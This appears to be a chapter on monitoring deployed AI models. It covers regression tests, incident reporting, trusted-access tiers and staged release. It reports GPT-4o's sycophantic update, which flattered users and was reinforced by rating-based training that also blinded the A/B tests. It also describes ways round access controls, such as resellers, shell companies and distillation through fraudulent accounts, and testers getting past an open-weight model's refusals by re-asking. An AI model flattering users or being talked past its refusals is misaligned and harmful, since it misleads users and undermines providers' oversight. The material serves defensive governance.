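After launch, a provider keeps changing a model by training new versions, rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and altering the software that runs the weights. Staff rerun a fixed set of tests on every update and compare the scores with the previous version's to see whether the change has done harm. The set should include the refusal and dangerous-capability tests from the risk assessment, as well as tests of coding or mathematics.

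Fixed tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so providers also watch live use. They count how often users press thumbs-down, repeat a question or run into a refusal. In an A/B test, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. Complaints are the messiest source of information, but they can reveal faults that no test covers.

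A rollback rule sets in advance how far a measure can change before the provider restores the old version, and who can order the rollback, including outside working hours. The provider has to keep the old version ready to run.

#### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

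OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had scored well on fixed tests and that users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in reinforcement learning, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The A/B tests also included thumbs ratings among their measures. Because the model had been trained to earn good ratings, the tests were a poor way to detect flattery.

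By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was a fairly quick recovery, but the worse mistake came before launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality flaws, even when the metrics are good.

#### The bugs that made Claude worse

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to faults in the software that served the model.

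The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users much more than others. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes dropped the most probable next token. An older workaround had hidden this third bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

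Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had not picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

A rough calculation shows why the first bug was hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a set of problems but only 30% on the wrong server. Sending 0.8% of requests there lowers the average by 0.4 percentage points. A tester would need about 158,000 problems in each of the two runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests go there, the average falls by 8 points, and about 450 problems per run would be enough. But the test would have to run through the live service during the hours when that many requests are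 misrouted.

Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but a similar problem returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products but did not affect the API. One bug, which Willison (2026) singled out, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a user returned to an idle session, so the model seemed forgetful. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected different users on a different schedule, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Tests through the API alone would have missed these problems. The Code's Measure 3.5 addresses this gap by requiring providers to monitor the model inside their own products too.

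Most of these faults concerned quality more than safety. But a provider that takes weeks to notice bad answers, even when users complain, might take longer to notice a broken safeguard, because users have no reason to complain when a forbidden request succeeds. The provider should therefore send known harmful test requests through the live service every day and check that the filters still block them.

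### Misuse across many conversations

To find a covert operation, the provider has to study what an account or group of accounts does over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges.

Staff cannot read millions of private conversations, so they need summaries. In one design, a language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details, and software groups similar descriptions. Analysts see only the groups above a minimum size. They could notice a sudden rise in questions about water-treatment controls without opening any chats. The minimum size protects individuals' privacy, but it can hide a plot involving only a few people.

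Linking accounts helps investigators detect small groups. Accounts that share a payment card or a device, or that paste in the same unusual instructions, may belong to one operator. Any single clue is weak. For example, a university or a VPN can put thousands of strangers behind one network address. Investigators therefore look for several clues together, then read the suspicious accounts' conversations and search the internet for their output.

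Searching beyond a company's own logs can matter most when investigating misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry into AI-written social media posts that led to a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that the institute had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models, so the company's logs showed mainly the advertising for them.

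#### The Russian and Iranian operations

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had acted against two more campaigns. A Russian group was trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. It appeared to control a research body called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". An Iranian group wrote about the US-Iran war under the names of seven invented journalists.

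The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A filter would have little reason to block these progress reports, but they gave investigators an unusually good view of the operation. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the group probably ran the centre because the reports covered pay scales, hiring and firing.

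Most of the campaign did not appear in the logs. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by staff in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but this was a minority of their work.

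OpenAI could not rely on the operators' own reports either, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused. In one report, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report such an event at one school, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to Polish coverage of it. News reports like these let investigators check a claim they could not confirm from the logs alone.

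On a six-point scale of impact, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5, the highest rating it has given, and the Iranian articles 4. Antoniuk reports that the Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI found links between the Russian group and Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, but it did not name a government agency. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm, which OpenAI could not identify.

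OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This count does not give a detection rate, because the number of operations OpenAI missed is unknown. Careless operators are probably overrepresented among those caught. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher, told NPR that the Russian operators' attempt to save themselves work had helped get them caught.

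OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may also use different companies' AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider could see only part of it. Bans and identity checks make it harder for operators to return, though both groups had already used VPNs to hide their location.

### When an incident starts the clock

If the model is involved in serious harm, Article 55 requires the provider to tell the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code gives exact deadlines, but the provider first has to find out that something has happened. For this, Samwald and colleagues point to the eleven example methods in Measure 3.5:

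- **Reports from users and outsiders:** user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding faults, and regular talks with people the model affects.
- **Outside testing:** community evaluations and public leaderboards, and support for independent research.
- **Public traces:** patterns of use in software repositories, known malware, forums and social media.
- **The provider's own records:** privacy-preserving logs, breaches of the rules of use, and signals that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning.

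A provider must consider these methods but need not use all of them. Unless its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, it must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. To track incidents, it must also use sources such as police reports and the press, and make it easy for companies that build on the model to report problems.

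| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the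 EU AI Act* points out, so a provider gains little by waiting until it is certain.

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on that article does not cover the reporting duty for systemic-risk models. US states have their own rules.

#### A hospital attack, day by day

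Suppose a criminal uses a model to write an exploit and shuts down a hospital's computers with it on 1 March. The provider sees the news but has no reason to think its model was involved. On 4 March, police send the provider a file from the criminal's laptop, and investigators match it to a conversation on one of the provider's accounts.

The attack is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the provider has until 9 March to report it. If the disruption to the hospital also counts as serious and irreversible, the deadline is 6 March. Nobody yet knows whether the hospital can recover its records, so the sensible choice is to report by 6 March.

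The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence that it was involved. It also covers the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider does not know something yet, it should say so in the report.

On 10 March, the hospital announces that a patient died after an ambulance had to go elsewhere. The ten-day limit for reporting deaths runs from the day the provider learned of its model's involvement *in the incident*, so on a strict reading the deadline is 14 March. The provider could argue that it had no death to report until 10 March, but sending the new information by 14 March avoids that dispute.

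Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first is due by 3 April. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. If the provider completes these steps on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The final report must add a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs that led to the attack, any safeguards that failed or that the criminal got around, and any related pattern from monitoring, such as earlier near misses. If the provider deleted the conversations in February, it may be unable to explain what happened. Samwald and colleagues therefore want providers to track relevant information before an incident occurs. Afterwards, the provider must keep its incident documentation for at least five years.

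### What should reopen the risk assessment

The provider reopens the risk assessment if a finding materially undermines its case that the model is safe enough. It should name some of these findings in advance. If the provider argued in its report that criminals could not get exploits past the filters, the hospital attack would directly contradict that claim.

| Finding | What should follow |
|---|---|
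| A bug lowers answer quality | Fix it and check whether it also affected safeguards; reassess if the safety case relied on them |
| A planned update materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies | Complete the new assessment and report before releasing the update |
| People start using the model in a materially different way | Reassess if the old harm scenarios no longer fit |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Reassess if it undermines the earlier reasoning, even if a competitor's model was involved |
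| Better tests show that earlier ones understated the risk | Reassess using the better tests |

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. If the hospital had blocked the exploit, the reporting deadlines would not have applied, but the provider would have learned just as much about its filters.

The October influence operations are a harder case. A campaign that reached schools and legislators is clearly relevant to the risk of harmful manipulation, but the provider also has to judge how much the model contributed. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Linvill saw a larger contribution in the Iranian case, because the model helped the group write English convincing enough for real outlets to publish. If Linvill is right, a provider should revisit any assessment that assumed editors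 would spot such articles.

Sometimes the provider's whole method of managing risk is at fault. The Code requires the provider to review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if incidents or weakened safeguards cast doubt on it.

### Where the provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read it later. If the criminal in the hospital case had used the model through such a customer, the provider might have had nothing to match with the police file. A contract can reduce the problem by requiring the customer to keep its own logs and hand over the relevant ones after a serious incident.

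Privacy law limits how much providers can monitor users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Preventing serious harm can justify keeping some logs, but keeping every conversation for years would be hard to justify. The Code's five-year rule covers only incident documentation and is subject to other EU law. A provider might delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones longer, but it would then lose much of the evidence about an operation whose requests look ordinary.

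Limits on staff access made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce, because Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from freely examining conversations that users had not reported. Those controls also stop employees from browsing private chats, so removing them would be a poor solution. A button that lets a user share one bad conversation gives engineers evidence without giving them access to the user's other conversations.

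When another company hosts the model, the provider may depend on that company for logs and repairs. Anthropic could measure the routing bug on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where it affected a much smaller share of requests. But when Anthropic published its account, the fix was in place on its own platforms and Google's and not yet fully rolled out on Amazon's. The provider and the host need to agree beforehand who watches for misuse, who keeps the records and how quickly a rollback must happen.

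When people run downloaded weights on their own computers, the provider has no logs to search. It can search public forums and malware, listen to researchers and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install that version. If the Russian group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, its reports about wages and hiring would have stayed on those computers, and investigators would have had to start from the fakes they could find in public.

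## Controlling who can use which capabilities

A text filter cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request, so providers of the strongest models have begun to check who their users are. They keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people and organisations that pass the checks, an arrangement they call trusted access.

Vetted users and the public may be using the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos model, which only vetted users can access, is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but with different safeguards. A provider can also train a separate version that refuses less, as OpenAI has done for cybersecurity.

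### How to set up access tiers

A provider can set up such a scheme in six steps.

1. Sort the model's abilities by the harm they could do. In cybersecurity, explaining a known flaw is near the bottom, writing a working exploit is higher, and attacking a power grid's control systems is at the top.
2. Define a tier of users for each level and decide what evidence each tier requires.
3. Verify each applicant's identity and purpose.
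4. Grant the least access the work needs. A grant should cover named people and one subject, and it should stay off until someone turns it on.
5. Watch what approved users do, because they now meet fewer automatic blocks.
6. Withdraw access when someone leaves the team, breaks the rules or lets their security lapse.

The third step is the weakest, because no document shows what a person intends.

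| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | The applicant is probably the person on the document | What the person intends, and who is paying them |
| Business registration | The company legally exists | Whether it does real work |
| Professional certificate or published research | The applicant has skills and a history in the field | Whether the applicant will use them lawfully |
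| Written permission from a system's owner | The owner has agreed to the test | Whether the tester will stay within the agreed limits |
| Hardware key at login | Someone holding the registered device is logging in | Whether that is the person the provider approved |
| Payment and network details | Several accounts may belong together | Who is behind them |
| Usage logs | What the account asked for and received | What the user did with the answers |

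Identity checks still deter some misuse because a provider that knows a user's real name can ban them permanently or report them to the police. The checks work best against people with something to lose, such as a career in security, and worst against foreign intelligence officers with convincing false papers.

### OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity

TechRound reports that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot built around GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cybersecurity. The program at first relied on automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added more tiers for people willing to prove that they were cyber defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

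That expansion, on 14 April, was meant to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled software for flaws or malware without the source code. OpenAI initially limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary use, Blue and Red. Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most security teams, reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red covers penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) and exploit development. Every Red organisation can use the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

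OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its strongest general models only under Red. In September, it said Blue users would get access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after a small group of testers, but by late November Blue users still had Astra only with standard safeguards. They therefore did not yet have the Blue settings under which OpenAI measured Astra's 92% success rate at writing demonstration exploits.

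#### What applicants must show

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. The key holds a secret that cannot leave the device and uses it at login to sign a one-off challenge from the genuine site, so a thief can do little with a stolen password or a fake login page.

OpenAI turns off password and text-message logins on these accounts and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. An approved user who later disables the extra security can lose Daybreak access and have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

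OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for organisations. After an organisation fills in a form, the verification company Persona checks the business and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible. A Red organisation must use single sign-on, which routes every login through its own staff directory. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

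After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request. This follows the principle of least access well, since the same engineer can do ordinary programming with the ordinary safeguards.

#### Uses that stay banned

Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell or share their access, or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI also bans dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond the permission granted. Some safeguards remain even under Red. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

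#### Accounts that get less than the public

With Astra's stricter refusals and wider monitoring for higher-risk accounts, OpenAI can act on suspicion before it has enough evidence for a ban.

A risk score can be wrong, and the user may never learn why the model has become less helpful. OpenAI announced these restrictions without explaining how it scores accounts or how a user could contest the result. A provider that scores accounts should at least review the scores regularly and let them fall again. Otherwise, a student who once asked about hacking could remain under suspicion for years.

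### Anthropic, Google and the schemes for biology

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operations and interbank transfers. The US government takes part in reviews for this third tier.

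The checks become stricter with each tier. An in-house red team (a company's own staff who attack its systems to test them) must show that the company has an established security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It must also give evidence of its skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic limits this tier to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Anthropic's API console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

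Suppose a hospital with only ordinary security staff hires an outside firm to simulate an attack on its network. The firm has to apply for access to the model, and it needs a second approval to work for clients. The hospital receives a report that the firm's staff have reviewed and never prompts the model itself. This keeps the number of people with direct access small, but the hospital has to trust the firm.

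Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with virology.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is more selective and gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Members may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, and must track how employees use it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that a select group of Fairwind members got Gemini 4 Argon first.

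#### Vetting biologists

Better classifiers can remove some of the need for vetting. Fable 5 had been passing many biology questions to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier follows and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut these switches by about 85% in testing. People asking about their symptoms or lab results benefited without having to identify themselves.

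Fable 5 still handed over professional research questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Anthropic planned to serve researchers in these fields through vetted access, and it now offers Mythos 5.2 to approved life scientists through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI also concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must show that its research fits its institutional mission. The terms describe controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews and a named person who oversees use. The organisation must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A separate application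 covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology.

| Scheme | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key, or business verification | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Standard safeguards stay on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | Exploit work, cyber models, fewer refusals from Astra | Internal use only |
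| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; stronger login required | Malware analysis, confirming flaws | Client work needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of testing work, staff background checks | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems | 25 users |
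| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations | Check of security history and ethical record | Gemini for cyber; the repair agent CodeMender | Internal security teams only |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Affiliation, purpose, controls against insiders | General models for approved biology work | Approved uses only |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life scientists | Vetting by Anthropic | Advanced biology on Mythos 5.2 | 30-day data retention by default |

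OpenAI and Anthropic offer individuals a way to get access for defensive cyber work, but reserve access for offensive work for organisations. This seems sensible, because an organisation has more to lose and can supervise its staff. But it also gives attackers who want the most dangerous capabilities good reason to pose as a company or break into one.

### Ways round the checks

The simplest way to get around access controls is to use somebody else's access. An attacker can steal an account, or an approved user can lend one to a colleague. Hardware keys make theft by phishing much harder, but a user can still hand over the key. Single sign-on helps when staff leave, since the employer can revoke their access in one place.

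Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in its Defense tier to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them, and it recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials instead, which a thief would have less time to use.

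Resellers buy access in bulk and sell it to people the provider has never checked. A provider whose contract forbids this can close the account, but it has to detect the resale first. One sign of resale is an account whose requests come from many places or cover unrelated projects at all hours.

A shell customer is a company that someone sets up or takes over to obtain access. Its registration papers may be genuine. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks small testing firms without a recognised industry credential for a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source. These requirements make a shell slower and more expensive to build, though a government could afford one.

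A compromised partner is harder to detect because it passed the checks honestly. An intruder on its network or a disloyal employee looks like an approved user to the provider. The provider can require controls on outgoing network traffic and compare each person's requests with the work described in the application. The provider also depends on the partner to report a break-in promptly.

Access through other companies' platforms can also hide the real user. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through virtual infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties. The researchers also disguised the purpose of their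 work, so checking only the account or only the text could have missed them.

#### Copying a model through its answers

Some customers want a model's outputs as training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same through ordinary accounts, without access to the model's weights.

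Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use.

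Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

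A limit on each account would have achieved little. The three companies' exchanges totaled about 16.6 million, or roughly 690 per account, which a heavy user of a coding tool could easily reach. The provider has to identify linked accounts first, then set limits on each group as a whole.

Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, matching network addresses and identical timing. It also looked for tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. It has since tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often. By June, Fable 5's filters also covered attempts to extract or replicate its abilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

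All these figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of the companies it accused. TechInformed reported that none of the three had publicly responded by the time it published. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got round OpenAI's access restrictions, which partly supports the charge against DeepSeek. The legal position is less clear, because Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of corporate law, while Anthropic's post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

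Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, especially for coding skills, which also help with cyberattacks. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copies improved. Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It did not publish the evidence about their training needed to support this.

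### Who loses under verification

The upper tiers disadvantage independent researchers most, because Red Team Access and Daybreak Red do not accept individual applicants. A freelance penetration tester may do the same work as a colleague at a large firm and still not qualify. Small firms can apply, but a six-month-old startup may lack both an industry credential and a year of registration. Large companies already have the certificates and legal staff an application requires.

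Access can also depend on country, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considered whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access, and that it was more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Those risks are real, but excluding a country can also deny access to people defending its hospitals, and a state-backed group there has the money to hide its identity by applying through a foreign company.

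Other people fail for practical reasons, such as having no government photo ID, no phone with a camera, or no money for a paid plan and a hardware key. OpenAI's support staff cannot override or explain a rejection. OpenAI has also admitted that an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access, and that those who reapply might not get it back. A fair scheme needs a person who can review mistakes and accept other evidence, such as a reference from an employer.

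#### The cost in privacy

Applicants submit identity documents and sometimes a selfie, and once they are approved, their work becomes more visible to the provider. Anthropic requires data retention so it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what the automated systems flag. A security team's prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider's systems.

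Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also raises a concern about governments, noting that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches the window in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. The match does not show that officials can read customers' prompts, but customers with secrets have reason to ask whether they can.

Anthropic plans a compromise in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Until that is ready, it lets some customers with an existing exemption keep zero data retention, even though this limits what investigators can see.

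#### The case for vetting

OpenAI says it is neither practical nor appropriate for it to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it prefers "verification, trust signals, and accountability". But it still decides who passes verification. The stronger argument for verifying users is that without it, OpenAI would have to refuse defenders along with attackers.

Some users are approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this one case doesn't show what happened to the people the companies turned down. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

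An invented example shows why it makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous abilities. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 50 are attackers. A basic check stops 40 of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, about 500 people, or 12 or 13 for each attacker it stops. A second check stops 5 of the remaining 10 attackers but rejects 10% of the remaining honest applicants, about 945 people, or 189 for each attacker it stops.

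Rejecting some genuine applicants may be justified to keep someone from attacking a power grid, but hardly to keep someone from analysing malware. To judge whether its checks are justified, a provider needs to know how many applicants it rejects, how many of them later prove to be genuine, and how many verified users it has to ban. It should break these figures down by country and size of organisation, since a low overall rejection rate could hide the rejection of almost every small firm outside the United States.

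## Releasing capability in stages

In addition to vetting who may use a dangerous ability, a provider can control when they get it by releasing it in stages. The provider starts with a few users it can watch closely and widens access as it gathers evidence. The Code lets the provider decide how many stages to use and what each one should show.

### The stages and what a provider can undo

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the provider can still undo |
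|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Some staff and the provider's own AI agents | It can shut the model down and delete every copy, but cannot reverse what an agent has done to an outside system |
| Outside testers | A few evaluators under contract | It can close their accounts, but they keep what they learned about weaknesses |
| Vetted partners | Dozens or hundreds of checked organisations | It can withdraw access, but partners keep any flaws and exploits they found |
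| Limited public access | A small share of customers, or everyone with the riskiest abilities blocked | It can restore the old model, but users keep the answers they saved |
| General access | Anyone with an account | It can still withdraw the model, at the price of breaking products that customers built on it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own hardware | Nothing |

A provider can skip stages or stop partway. Anthropic has so far kept its Mythos models at the vetted stage.

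Each stage is harder to reverse than the one before, and the last, releasing the weights, is permanent. People who have the weights may not need fine-tuning to get past refusals. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

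### Why waiting can help

A small release lets a provider find problems while they can harm few people, but it reveals common problems far more reliably than rare ones. If one user in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. The chance rises to 18% with 20,000 users and reaches 95% with about 300,000. A provider that releases the model directly to 100 million users gives about 1,000 attackers access at once.

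This arithmetic holds only if trial users resemble the public. Vetted partners don't, because the provider chose them for being trustworthy, so a clean record among them is weak evidence that the public won't misuse the model. It is better evidence about accidents, such as agents exceeding their instructions.

Waiting can also give defenders a head start. If software companies get a model that can find security flaws before criminals get it, they can repair their products first. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes ship a patch within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that fast, so a head start helps less against biological threats.

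OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published the smallest of four versions in February, citing the risk of fake news and spam, and released the larger ones in May, August and November. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had already begun building their own copies, so staging could not have delayed the technology's spread for long.

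### An example with six gates

A release gate is a written rule for moving from one stage to the next. The table shows gates for a hypothetical provider whose new model can probably find and exploit unknown software flaws. The numbers are illustrative, and a less dangerous model would justify shorter waits.

| Step | Evidence required | Minimum time in the previous stage | What stops or reverses the step | Who decides |
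|---|---|---|---|---|
| To internal use | Capability tests on an early copy; isolation that held in a drill | 1 week in a sealed test environment | The model reaches any system outside its task | Head of security |
| To outside testers | Monitors that catch 95% of planted misbehaviour; no unexplained serious alerts | 3 weeks | A tester's account leaks | Head of safety |
| To 50 vetted partners | The testers' written findings; a fix for every universal jailbreak they found; enough staff to check and report flaws | 4 weeks | A partner misuses the model or loses control of an account | Release committee, with a veto for the head of safety |
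| To 1% of customers, with exploit work blocked | Partners have fixed 80% of the critical flaws they found; filters withstand newly written attacks | 90 days | Someone gets a working exploit past the filters | Release committee, with the same veto |
| To all customers | The misuse rate has not risen as access widened | 6 weeks | Investigators trace a serious incident to the model | Chief executive, if the head of safety agrees |
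| To downloadable weights | Acceptable risk in tests on a copy with its safeguards removed and hostile fine-tuning added | 6 months | Nothing, once the weights are public | Board, with a written opinion from an outside evaluator |

If partners have fixed only half of the critical flaws after 90 days, the provider has to keep waiting, but repairs may stall and a rival may publish a similar model. The provider should therefore set a later date, perhaps day 180, when the committee has to decide again. The committee might then keep the restriction or, if waiting no longer helps, release the model with tighter filters.

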